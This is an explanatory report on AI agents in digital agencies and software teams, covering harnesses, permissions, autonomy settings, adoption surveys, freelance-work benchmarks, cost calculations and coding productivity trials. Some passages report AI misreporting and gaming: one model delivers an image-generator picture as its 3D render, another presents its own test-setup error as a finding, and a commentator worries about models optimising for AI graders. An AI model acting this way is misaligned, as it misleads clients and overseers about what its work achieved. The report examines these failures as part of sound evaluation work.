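# Autonomous AI agents in digital agencies and software teams: uses, failures and oversight

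## What are these agents, and what work are they given?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out on a file, a website or an advertising account and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action, until it stops. A chatbot only answers, leaving a person to act on the answer. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a write-up of a poll by the question-and-answer site for programmers, coding agents became established in late 2024 and early 2025. Digital agencies, which build websites, run advertising and compile market research for other companies, now use agents as well.

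### One small task, step by step

Suppose a client tells its agency that its website's contact form shows a thank-you message but no enquiries arrive. A developer at the agency opens an agent in the folder containing the site's code and types in the complaint. This invented example follows the sequence that Bolin (2026), an OpenAI employee, describes for the company's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

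1. The software around the model assembles a prompt, which is everything the model will read. It contains descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask, any standing instructions for the project, and finally the developer's complaint, which is the goal.
2. The model writes a short plan: reproduce the fault, find the code responsible, repair it, test again.
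3. The model requests a tool call, meaning one action through software. Here it asks for a test submission of the form on staging, a copy of the site that customers do not see. The model only writes the request; the software executes it.
4. The result comes back as text. The mail service refused the message because a setting was missing. The software adds this to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.
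5. With the error in view, the model asks for a search of the code, reads the file that sends the mail, finds that it looks for the setting under an outdated name, and requests an edit.
6. The model requests the same test again, and the mail service accepts the message. The model asks for no more tools and writes a closing statement that the form works. That statement ends the loop.

Nothing in the loop checks the agent's closing statement. The mail service accepted a test message, but nobody has looked in the client's inbox, and the repair is still on staging, not in production (the live site). Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with Codex, recommends in its glossary that users give an agent a check it can run, such as automated tests. Without one, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself".

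### The harness and the context window

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It supplies the tools, memory, permissions and rules for stopping. In Anthropic's usage, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. An agency can change much of the harness, which contains most of the practical controls, but not the model it rents.

The model has no memory between steps, so Codex sends the full history with each request. If every step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the hundredth request contains about 100,000 tokens, and all hundred requests together contain about 5 million. The total rises with the square of the number of steps. Bolin acknowledges this but explains that Codex avoids much of the computation by reusing earlier work, which is possible only while the earlier part of the prompt stays exactly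 the same.

The larger constraint is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request and fill it. Before that happens, the harness compacts the history, replacing the record of the work with a shorter version. In Codex, part of the shorter version is encrypted, so a developer cannot read that part. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear. Long runs can go wrong when an early instruction such as "leave the booking page alone" is lost this way. The instruction is safer in the project's standing instruction file, because Claude Code rereads that file from disk after compaction.

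Sub-agents are another way to save space in the main agent's context window. The main agent hands part of the job, such as a search through four hundred files, to a second agent with its own context window. It gets back a summary and works from that, without the evidence behind it. But in Stack Overflow's poll, 69% of respondents who described their set-up ran a single agent.

### Connections, instructions and permissions

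Many agents now connect to systems beyond the developer's machine through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A small program called an MCP server gives the agent new tools, such as reading a database, posting to a team's chat or operating a browser. These tools can fall outside the harness's protections. Codex runs its built-in command tool in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers run outside the sandbox and must enforce their own limits. If an agency connected an advertising account to Codex through MCP, any spending cap would have to come from the MCP server or the advertising platform.

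Much of the later discussion of oversight depends on the distinction between instructions and permissions. An instruction is text meant to guide how the model behaves. A permission is a limit enforced by software outside the model. "Do not publish to the live site" is an instruction, and the model will usually follow it. A rule in the harness that blocks the publishing command is a permission, and it applies whatever the model has read, forgotten or misunderstood. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its guide to permissions, where it says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

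Claude Code first checks the rules that deny an action, then those that make the agent ask for permission, then those that allow it. A rule that denies every command to Amazon's cloud service will therefore block a harmless one even if a narrower rule allows it. But a rule that denies commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, misses the same command written slightly differently. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. For limits that must hold, it points users to sandboxing, in which the operating system enforces them.

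According to teaching slides from UT Austin, an organisation should deliberately settle two questions: what the agent can access, and when it must ask for permission. An agency can answer these separately. For example, it might let an agent change anything on the staging site without asking, but give it no password for the live site.

### Four degrees of autonomy

Agents vary widely in how much they do before a person looks at their work. It is useful to distinguish four degrees of autonomy, and Claude Code has settings that roughly match each one.

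- The agent suggests. In plan mode it reads the files and proposes changes, and leaves the site's code as it was.
- The agent acts after approval. In manual mode it stops before file edits and most commands until the user agrees.
- The agent acts and reports. It edits files without asking, and the user sees the result afterwards. In "auto" mode a separate model reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky.
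- The agent runs unattended. A script or a schedule starts it, or it works on a remote server after the developer has closed the laptop.

The degree of autonomy depends more on the action than on the agent. In the contact-form case, the developer might let the agent edit freely, require approval before publication and forbid it to open the database of past enquiries. The choice should depend on whether someone can undo the action. Claude Code copies each file before its editing tools change it so that the user can go back, but Anthropic states that this cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Advertising work consists largely of remote actions. If an agent raises a budget, restoring the old setting does not recover the money spent before anyone noticed.

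Default settings are moving towards more autonomy. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default. Users have been more cautious. In April 2026, 63% of respondents to a Stack Overflow survey rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of respondents to the site's larger annual survey, which ran from June to August, said they trust AI with important decisions.

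People also sort coding agents by where they run. An agent inside a code editor shows its changes in the window where the developer is already reading the code. An agent on the command line, the text window where developers type commands, is easier to start from a script, run in several copies or leave unattended. Anthropic and OpenAI each build their editor and command-line versions on the same harness, so where an agent runs affects how likely a person is to be watching more than it affects what the agent can do. Unlike these agents, older assistants that complete lines in the file on screen do not run commands or move between files by themselves.

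### Coding, campaigns and research

Coding is the most developed of the three kinds of work covered here. Agents fix bugs, add features, write tests and, where permitted, publish the result. Marc Backes, a senior engineer at the software company Directus, now spends more of his time asking agents to do work he used to do himself, and finds it "definitely less fulfilling", according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026). Among respondents to the annual Stack Overflow survey who build their own software with AI, 54% make products for customers, ITmedia reports.

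In campaign automation, an agent reads the results of an advertising campaign and changes bids, budgets, audiences or advertisements. Half of US marketing agencies use agentic AI for "marketing execution", according to *Nine In 10 US Marketing Agencies Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026), a press release from Forrester, which sells research and advice to executives. "Marketing execution" could include drafting advertisements as well as spending money on them. Forrester's *The Cost Of AI Productivity Is Less Creativity* names Code and Theory, DEPT, Havas, Horizon Media, Omnicom, PMG and Publicis as agencies that build advanced systems with agents, but does not describe what the systems do. The list is therefore evidence of investment, but not of how much any agent may change in a client's live account.

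Research agents search the web and a client's documents over many steps and compile their findings into a report on, for instance, a competitor's prices. Public evidence about their use is even more limited. Forrester reports that 70% of agencies use generative AI for research and competitive intelligence, and 74% use it to summarise documents and communications, but these figures cover every kind of generative AI, including an employee pasting a competitor's brochure into a chatbot. The release does not link any research use to a named agency.

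### Working in other people's accounts

An agency that uses an agent puts its clients' property at risk, while a software company that runs one on its own product risks its own. The agency works with each client's website, advertising account and budget, customer list, and brand. The client gives the agency access, an employee signs in, and the agent can then reach whatever that employee can. Anthropic says that Claude Code can do anything the user could do from the command line. A client that granted access to people it had met may therefore not know that an agent has it too.

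An agency also does this for many clients at once, and the tools only partly separate one client's work from another's. Claude Code stores the agent's own notes and lasting command approvals by repository, the store that holds one project's code, so using one repository per client gives some separation. Connectors, which are MCP servers that a user adds to a Claude account, appear in Claude Code whenever the user signs in with that account, according to Anthropic's glossary. An employee repairing one client's contact form can therefore have a connector to another client's data available.

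Agencies also deal with platforms, such as Google or Meta, which run the advertising systems and set the terms of access to them. Platforms sell their own automation, and Forrester warns that agencies could lose part of their role to an automated technology partner. Clients add to the pressure on agencies by requesting cost efficiency more often than any other benefit of AI (71%, compared with 27% for revenue growth), while 61% of agencies treat AI as a cost of business. Agencies under this pressure have a reason to reduce the hours their staff spend checking agents' work.

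### How many use them

The most-cited adoption figures come from organisations with something to sell. The highest figures for software teams come from JetBrains Research (2026), part of a company that makes code editors and coding agents, and Temporal (2026), which sells infrastructure for running agents. The main source for agencies is Forrester's study with the 4As, the agencies' trade body. The study is based on a poll of nearly 200 decision makers at vice-president level or above, according to MediaPost's *Agencies Using AI To Boost Margins, Sacrificing Growth*.

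| Collector | Who answered, in 2026 | Use of agents | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains Research | Over 15,000 professional developers, May–July | 90% at least weekly, 68% daily | Sells coding tools, including agents |
| Temporal | Over 550 engineers and engineering leaders, April–May | 80.8% at least daily | Sells infrastructure for agents |
| Stack Overflow | 1,100 developers and other professionals, April | 59% at all, 37% daily | Runs a site that offers developers answers from other people |
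| Forrester and the 4As | Nearly 200 senior agency staff, April | 50% of agencies, for marketing execution | Forrester sells the full report; the 4As represents agencies |

The gap between 68% and 37% daily use is too large to be explained by a few weeks' difference in timing. Stack Overflow's poll included students and academics, but even among its full-stack developers, who work on both the visible and the hidden parts of a website, daily use was only 40%. Its annual survey, with 30,903 respondents, gives a better check. In that survey, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents, counted together, and 17.2% used no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. JetBrains' full report, which IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) covers, found that 96% of employed developers use at least one AI tool at work. Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample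 either, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, because they choose to take part and hear of the survey mainly through the site itself. It seems safe to say that more than half of developers use agents at work, but the 90% is probably high for the profession as a whole.

Use has grown quickly by any of these measures. Stack Overflow's figure was 31% a year earlier, and Temporal's figure for daily use was 47.3%. In a survey by JetBrains Research (2026), more than half of the employed developers who use coding agents said they had done over 60% of the past month's development tasks with an agent's help. Even the developers who write most of their code by hand, about 23% of the total, said that agents produce roughly a tenth of their code.

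The figures for agencies are less reliable. Half of the people in media and advertising who answered Stack Overflow's poll use agents daily, compared with 44% in software development. But they came to the poll through a site for programmers, and its sample of 1,100 was spread across thirteen or more industries, leaving few people in each. Forrester's 50% is a share of agencies, not people, and a vice-president may answer yes because of one trial in one team.

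## How much client work can an agent finish unaided, and when does that pay?

The best public evidence on how much of an agent's work a client would accept and pay for is the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed. In October 2025, the best agent matched the professional's work on 2.5% of them, or six projects. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched it on 15.8%, or 38 projects. An agency that gave such projects to Fable 5 would still have needed a person to redo about five in six. Trying the agent first can still save money if its attempts are cheap enough to make and check.

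### The 240 projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built the index with Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and kept the 43 that suited a standard test. They then hired 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They removed most of the resulting 550 projects during review and cleaning, and added some that they found elsewhere on the web or specially commissioned. The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's categories, including web development, data analysis, graphic design, video, architecture and 3D modelling.

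Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. The freelancers reported their own hours and prices. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The median is probably the better guide for an agency's routine jobs.

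The index excludes three kinds of work that agencies sell. The researchers left out work that needs direct contact with a client, such as customer service, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimisation. They also left out back-end development, which builds the part of a website that runs on the server, because judges could not easily assess it in a web browser. The briefs are also more complete than a real client's first email usually is, since the freelancer who had finished the job supplied the brief and the files, and the researchers chased anything that was missing. However, the index contains a lot of 3D modelling and animation, which agents do badly and many web agencies never sell. The 15.8% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agency, whose true figure could be higher or lower.

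### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The index's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 4.17%.

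The first published figure for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty due to sample size, since 38 successes in 240 attempts give a conventional 95% interval of about 12% to 21%. The ranking in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, maintained by Scale AI's research arm, doesn't include intervals. It still lists Fable 5 first and has no entries for later models such as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

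Some of the improvement may come from the harness and the budget. When the index launched, an agent could spend up to $30 per project. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, and gave them a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also raised the budget to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

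The Center for AI Safety also added what it calls a worker-critic loop. Agents tend to overrate their own output, so a second agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent revises until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The Center found that this improves results but gives no figure for the gain, so we can't tell how much of the overall rise came from better models and how much from a better setup. Agencies can copy the loop, though it uses more tokens.

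Outsiders can check little of this, because the two organisations publish only ten projects and keep the other 230 private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviews other organisations' benchmarks, has marked its *Remote Labor Index* page "Not enough info". The rate has risen more than sixfold, so the upward trend is hard to doubt, but the exact level deserves caution.

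### Judging the work

A judge reads the brief, opens the client's files and compares the agent's work with the professional's. They then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The first round used a panel of 40 judges, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025).

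Three judges vote on each project, and Scale Labs reports that they agree 94.4% of the time. But almost all the work fails, so judges would usually agree even if they chose at random which few projects to pass. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The reported figure is therefore weak evidence that the judges agree on which projects pass, and the automation rate is based on those projects.

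The way a project fails affects how long an agency must spend checking it. In Scale Labs' analysis, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or wrongly formatted files and 14.8% were inconsistent, for example a house that changed design between views. Some projects failed in several ways. A missing or corrupt file takes a minute to find, and a script can often find it. Recognising amateurish design takes an experienced reviewer, and work that looks good on the surface can hide the worst faults.

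In one example, GPT-5.5 had to produce a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Such pictures are normally rendered from a 3D model so that they match the plan. GPT-5.5's 3D model was crude and misshapen, and the agent instead made an attractive picture with an image generator and delivered it as the render. A project manager who looked only at the picture would have approved it. Someone had to open the 3D file and inspect its geometry to discover the substitution.

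An automated judge would make checking much cheaper, and the Center for AI Safety built one. The judge, itself an agent, opened both versions of a project in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The researchers adjusted one threshold until the judge passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that people had passed. On two models it had not graded before, the judge was too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. Its pass rates were about 2.9 and 2.3 times the human rates.

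The consequences for an agency would be worse than those multiples suggest. Even if the automated judge had passed every good project by GPT-5.5, people would have rejected at least 65% of the projects it passed. An agency that relied on the judge's approval would have sent clients about two bad projects for each good one. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a team could reasonably use one to choose between models, but not to decide which work to send to clients.

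The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the AI judge's poor computer skills. Judging a 3D project requires operating 3D software, which is one of the things agents do worst, so the judge shares the weaknesses of the agent it grades. The worker-critic loop may also have contributed, because work that an agent has revised until an AI critic approves is likely to please an AI judge, whether or not a client would like it. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, raises the same worry about OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which in his view is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value.

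### Why 65% can still be a fail

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, which is closer to agencies' client work than 3D modelling is. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee gets, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

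Epoch marked the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Yet *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

The score and the verdict are compatible because the score counts the requirements met, while an employer accepts only whole tasks. Suppose an agent builds a client's landing page with the right text and colours and a fast loading time, but the order button does nothing. The agent has met most of the requirements, but the client cannot use the page. Requirements also differ in difficulty, and agents tend to meet the easier ones. Hong and colleagues found that the models proposed promising research directions but struggled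 to turn them into runnable experiments.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader would have had to inspect the set-up to notice the error. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, but it crammed in so much information that the chart communicated little.

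Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. The tests are small, and Epoch wrote both the tasks and the standard. The tests also get harder as agents improve. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so the average over the remaining tasks excludes a job that was successfully delegated. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

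Vendors' scores need the same care. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that this test gives partial credit. Two stricter measures in the same announcement are closer to what a client needs. One is a test on spreadsheets and reports, where OpenAI says Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The other is a legal test that gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation.

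### The length of a task is a poor guide

Teams often give agents short jobs and keep the long ones for themselves. Work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, supports this approach. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent can run.

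METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, it is "at least 16 hours". In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its present tasks are too easy for the strongest models. The 12-hour estimate is therefore about the last one that an agency could use.

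METR's time-horizon figure for Opus 4.6 would have misled an agency that used it for general client work. The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a person 11.5 hours, so a reader of METR's figure might have expected Opus 4.6 to finish around half the projects. It finished 4.17%. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a person, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects became longer, whereas a time horizon is based on the assumption that they fall.

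The assumption that longer tasks are harder for agents works fairly well in coding, where a longer task usually contains more of the same kind of difficulty. Freelance work is too varied for it to hold. Agents still fail at transcribing music and testing games in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. The kind of work and the clarity of the brief are better guides to whether an agent can finish a job than the number of hours quoted.

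### The break-even test

Suppose an agency can buy an acceptable piece of work from a freelancer for a price V. Before doing so, it can let an agent try. The run costs a, and a person's time to check the result costs c. The agency pays both whatever happens. With probability p the work is acceptable and the agency is finished. Otherwise it throws the work away and pays the freelancer V after all. Its average bill is a + c + (1 − p)V, which is lower than V only if

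pV > a + c.

With Fable 5's rate of 0.158, the run and the check together must cost less than about $32 on the median project of $200, or about $100 on one at the mean of $632.60. If the run costs $10 and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, the agency has about 22 minutes to check a $200 project. In that time the reviewer must open every file, compare the work with the brief and notice any faked render.

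The table uses the budgets from the Center for AI Safety's tests to show how expensive the human work must be for an attempt to break even. It assumes that each run spends its whole budget.

| Agent | Automation rate | Budget per project | Break-even price if checking is free | Break-even price if checking costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 | $1,280 |
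| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 | $960 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | about $950 | about $1,140 |

These break-even prices are too high for a typical run, because the researchers chose budgets that most runs would not exhaust. Still, all are far above $200. The strongest model, Fable 5, does not have the lowest break-even price, because it succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8 but had three times the budget.

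The index has its own measure of savings, which is more favorable. Mazeika and colleagues call it "autoflation" and define it as the fall in the cost of completing all the projects when each is done by the cheapest successful method, human or AI. If the agents fail at a project, the project is counted at the human price. At a success rate of one in six, the measure leaves out most of the cost, because it omits the money spent on failed runs and the time a person needs to find out which runs failed.

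### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the check never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it misses a share q of the bad work, and that each bad piece that reaches a client costs the agency an extra H in refunds, apologies and lost business, on top of having the work redone. The condition becomes

pV > a + c + (1 − p)qH.

If the reviewer misses one bad piece in ten and each missed piece costs $500, the last term, the expected loss from missed work, is about $42 at Fable 5's success rate. The agency could spend only $32 on a $200 project, so the attempt loses money even if the run and the check are free. On a $632.60 project, about $58 remains for the run and the check. A cheap, hurried check misses more bad work, which raises q, so cutting the checking cost c can lose more money than it saves. Someone usually pays for the bad work that gets through. Jones cites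 a survey by BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, in which 40% of 1,150 US workers said that in the past month they had received low-quality AI work that they or a colleague had to redo.

The formula also gives failed work no value, but an expert can often repair a failed draft for less than it would cost to start again. If a failed draft saves the expert a fifth of the usual effort on average, the most the agency can spend on the run and the check roughly doubles, from $32 to about $65 on the $200 project and from $100 to about $206 on the larger one. Failed drafts can also waste an expert's time. For example, a designer may spend an hour finding out that a 3D model is beyond repair. If failed drafts add about 19% to the expert's effort, they cancel the whole benefit of the successes, even before the agency pays for tokens. An agency should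 therefore let its experts discard a draft early.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises the AI company xAI, told Jones he expects people and AI together to outperform either alone until AI alone becomes more efficient, as happened in chess. The Remote Labor Index measures agents working without people, so it cannot show how much a team gains when an expert steers the agent halfway through a job. Field studies of programmers give some evidence on this, but only for coding.

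V can also change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI sells agents and Upwork earns its income from freelance work, so both benefit from a finding that agent use and freelance work grow together. But if clients learn that an agent can do a job for a few dollars, they will not keep paying $200 for it, and the agency's saving will shrink with the price.

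### Choosing the tasks

The most important assumption is that p is the same for every project. A sensible agency would send an agent only some of its work. Suppose all 38 of Fable 5's successes had been among 60 projects that the agency could identify in advance. The success rate among those would be 63%, and the ceiling on a $200 project would rise from $32 to about $127. The ceiling would rise without any improvement in the model, because the agency would no longer pay for runs that had no chance of succeeding.

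Scale Labs found that the early successes were in audio jobs such as sound effects and separating a voice from music, images for logos and advertisements, report writing, and data retrieval. The models Epoch tested did best at clearly defined coding and data analysis tasks. In both tests, models did worst where the brief left a lot to judgment or taste.

An agent's success rate depends heavily on which tasks are chosen, and it can be high on narrow coding tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. Fable 5.1 solved the task in 58 of 63 runs (92%), at a total cost of $75, or $1.19 a run. If a developer would charge $50 for such a task, the agency can spend up to about $46 (92% of $50) on the run and the check. After paying for the run, that leaves enough for about 45 minutes of review at $60 an hour. The agency's own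 success rate will probably be lower, however, because work on a client's ten-year-old website may lack the clear test of success that a benchmark task has.

The same results show why retrying a failed task helps less than one might hope. Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, as the totals imply, the one it never solved accounts for three of its five failures. A failure is evidence that the task is hard for this model, so p is lower on the second attempt than on the first. The agency should repeat the break-even test with the lower value, and usually give the task to a person.

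Business workflows, in which an agent moves information between several programs, appear to fall between these extremes. On AutomationBench, a test of this work, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 5.2 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. At these rates, trying an agent on a $200 job pays if running it and checking its work costs less than about $80 to $110, depending on the model. This assumes that the score is the share of workflows finished and that the agency's jobs resemble those in the test.

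The best estimate of p comes from an agency's own records of what its reviewers accepted, kept separately for each kind of task. Small samples give only rough estimates. For example, ten acceptances in forty attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 40%. The rate can also change without any decision by the agency. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the interruption, it scored 54.8% on a software engineering test, about ten points lower than in June. Anthropic had added a safety filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often and passed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Scores on professional services hardly changed. An agency should therefore measure its rate again whenever the model behind its agent changes.

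### What a run costs

The price of a run is harder to predict than the price of a freelancer. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, the 5 million tokens in the earlier hundred-step example would cost about $40, before any discount for reused text. That exceeds the $32 ceiling. A two-hundred-step run would cost about $160. Repeated revisions from a critic lengthen the run, and a stuck agent runs up charges as fast as one making progress. A spending cap in the harness, set from pV before the run starts, keeps a failed attempt from costing more than a success would have saved.

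The choice of model matters as much as the length of the run. The analyst firm Signal65 calculates that $100 buys 41 correct tasks from Fable 5.1, 74 from Claude Opus 5 and 1,295 from Qwen3.8-27B, a small model. A correct task from Fable 5.1 therefore costs 1.8 times as much as one from Opus 5, but Fable 5.1 failed 7 workflows in 100 in Signal65's tests, while Opus 5 failed 14. The extra cost is worth paying if the failures it avoids would have reached a client, but not if an automated test would have caught them for free. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already do not justify the price of Fable 5.2.

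Prices are falling, although vendors' comparisons exaggerate the differences. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per task on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of Fable 5.2's. IBTimes UK notes that the comparison uses Fable at maximum effort and Astra at a lower setting, and that Fable's score covers 113 of the 122 tasks. The commentator thezvi also suspects that OpenAI chose graphs that flatter its own models, but he accepts that in most of them Astra reaches a given score for much less money. Cheaper runs reduce a but not c, so a person's time to check the work makes up a growing share of the cost. For a $1.19 coding run, it already makes up nearly all of it.

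Evidence on profit across whole companies is thin. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has little reason to play down the benefits. The figures are based on managers' own reports, and large firms take time to reorganise around a new tool, so the flat share does not prove that agents lose money. It is consistent with the break-even test, in which a firm can run many more agents and save nothing if it gives them the wrong tasks or has to check everything they produce.

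## Do coding agents make software teams faster without making the software worse?

Coding agents clearly help teams write more code and probably help them get more changes into their products. Releases have risen much less, and the largest study finds no increase in how much people use new apps. At a company that researchers followed for 28 months, quality did not suddenly fall, but people there now check a much smaller share of the code.

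### Four measures of output

Studies of coding agents often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Suppose an agency asks an agent to add online booking to a hotel's website.

- The agent writes code. Researchers count the lines, or the commits, which are saved bundles of related edits.
- A developer submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect. If they accept it, someone merges it into the project's main code.
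- The agency releases the new version, and the hotel's guests can use it.
- Guests book rooms through it, which is the value the client wanted.

The agent might write the booking page in an hour, but the hotel might still wait three weeks for it because nobody has had time to check the payment step. A gain on one measure, such as coding time, can lead to a smaller gain or none on the next, such as delivery time.

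### Code written

Lines of code exaggerate the gain because developers throw away much of what agents write. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories whose developers had installed a tool that logs the agent's work. The researchers replayed the edits in sequence to see which of the agents' lines reached a commit. In the September 2026 version of the data, 59.4% did. People deleted about 30%, and agents overwrote about 8%.

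The first version, from April 2026, gave 44.3%. Better agents may explain part of the rise, but the sample also changed. The first version covered only 205 repositories, and Claude Code's share of sessions has since fallen from 85% to 69%. Even 59.4% is probably too high, because the data exclude sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent wrote.

Code that a developer deletes can still show what the client doesn't want, but generating it uses tokens and time. Baumann and colleagues call it vibe coding when the agent writes at least 99% of the committed code. The median cost of vibe coding was $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when a person and an agent wrote the code together. Vibe coding also took about twice as long per committed line, although the logs omit time that developers spent coding before or after a session.

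### The 2025 slowdown and its follow-up

The best-known evidence against AI coding tools comes from a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The blogger Dubach notes that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which developers estimate their own gains.

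METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex more widely. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

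METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand. Leaving out such tasks makes the trial underestimate the benefit of AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. In addition, developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report their hours.

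METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it cannot say by how much. The 19% slowdown is still good evidence about early-2025 tools used by experts who knew their code well, but it is weak evidence about the agents teams use now.

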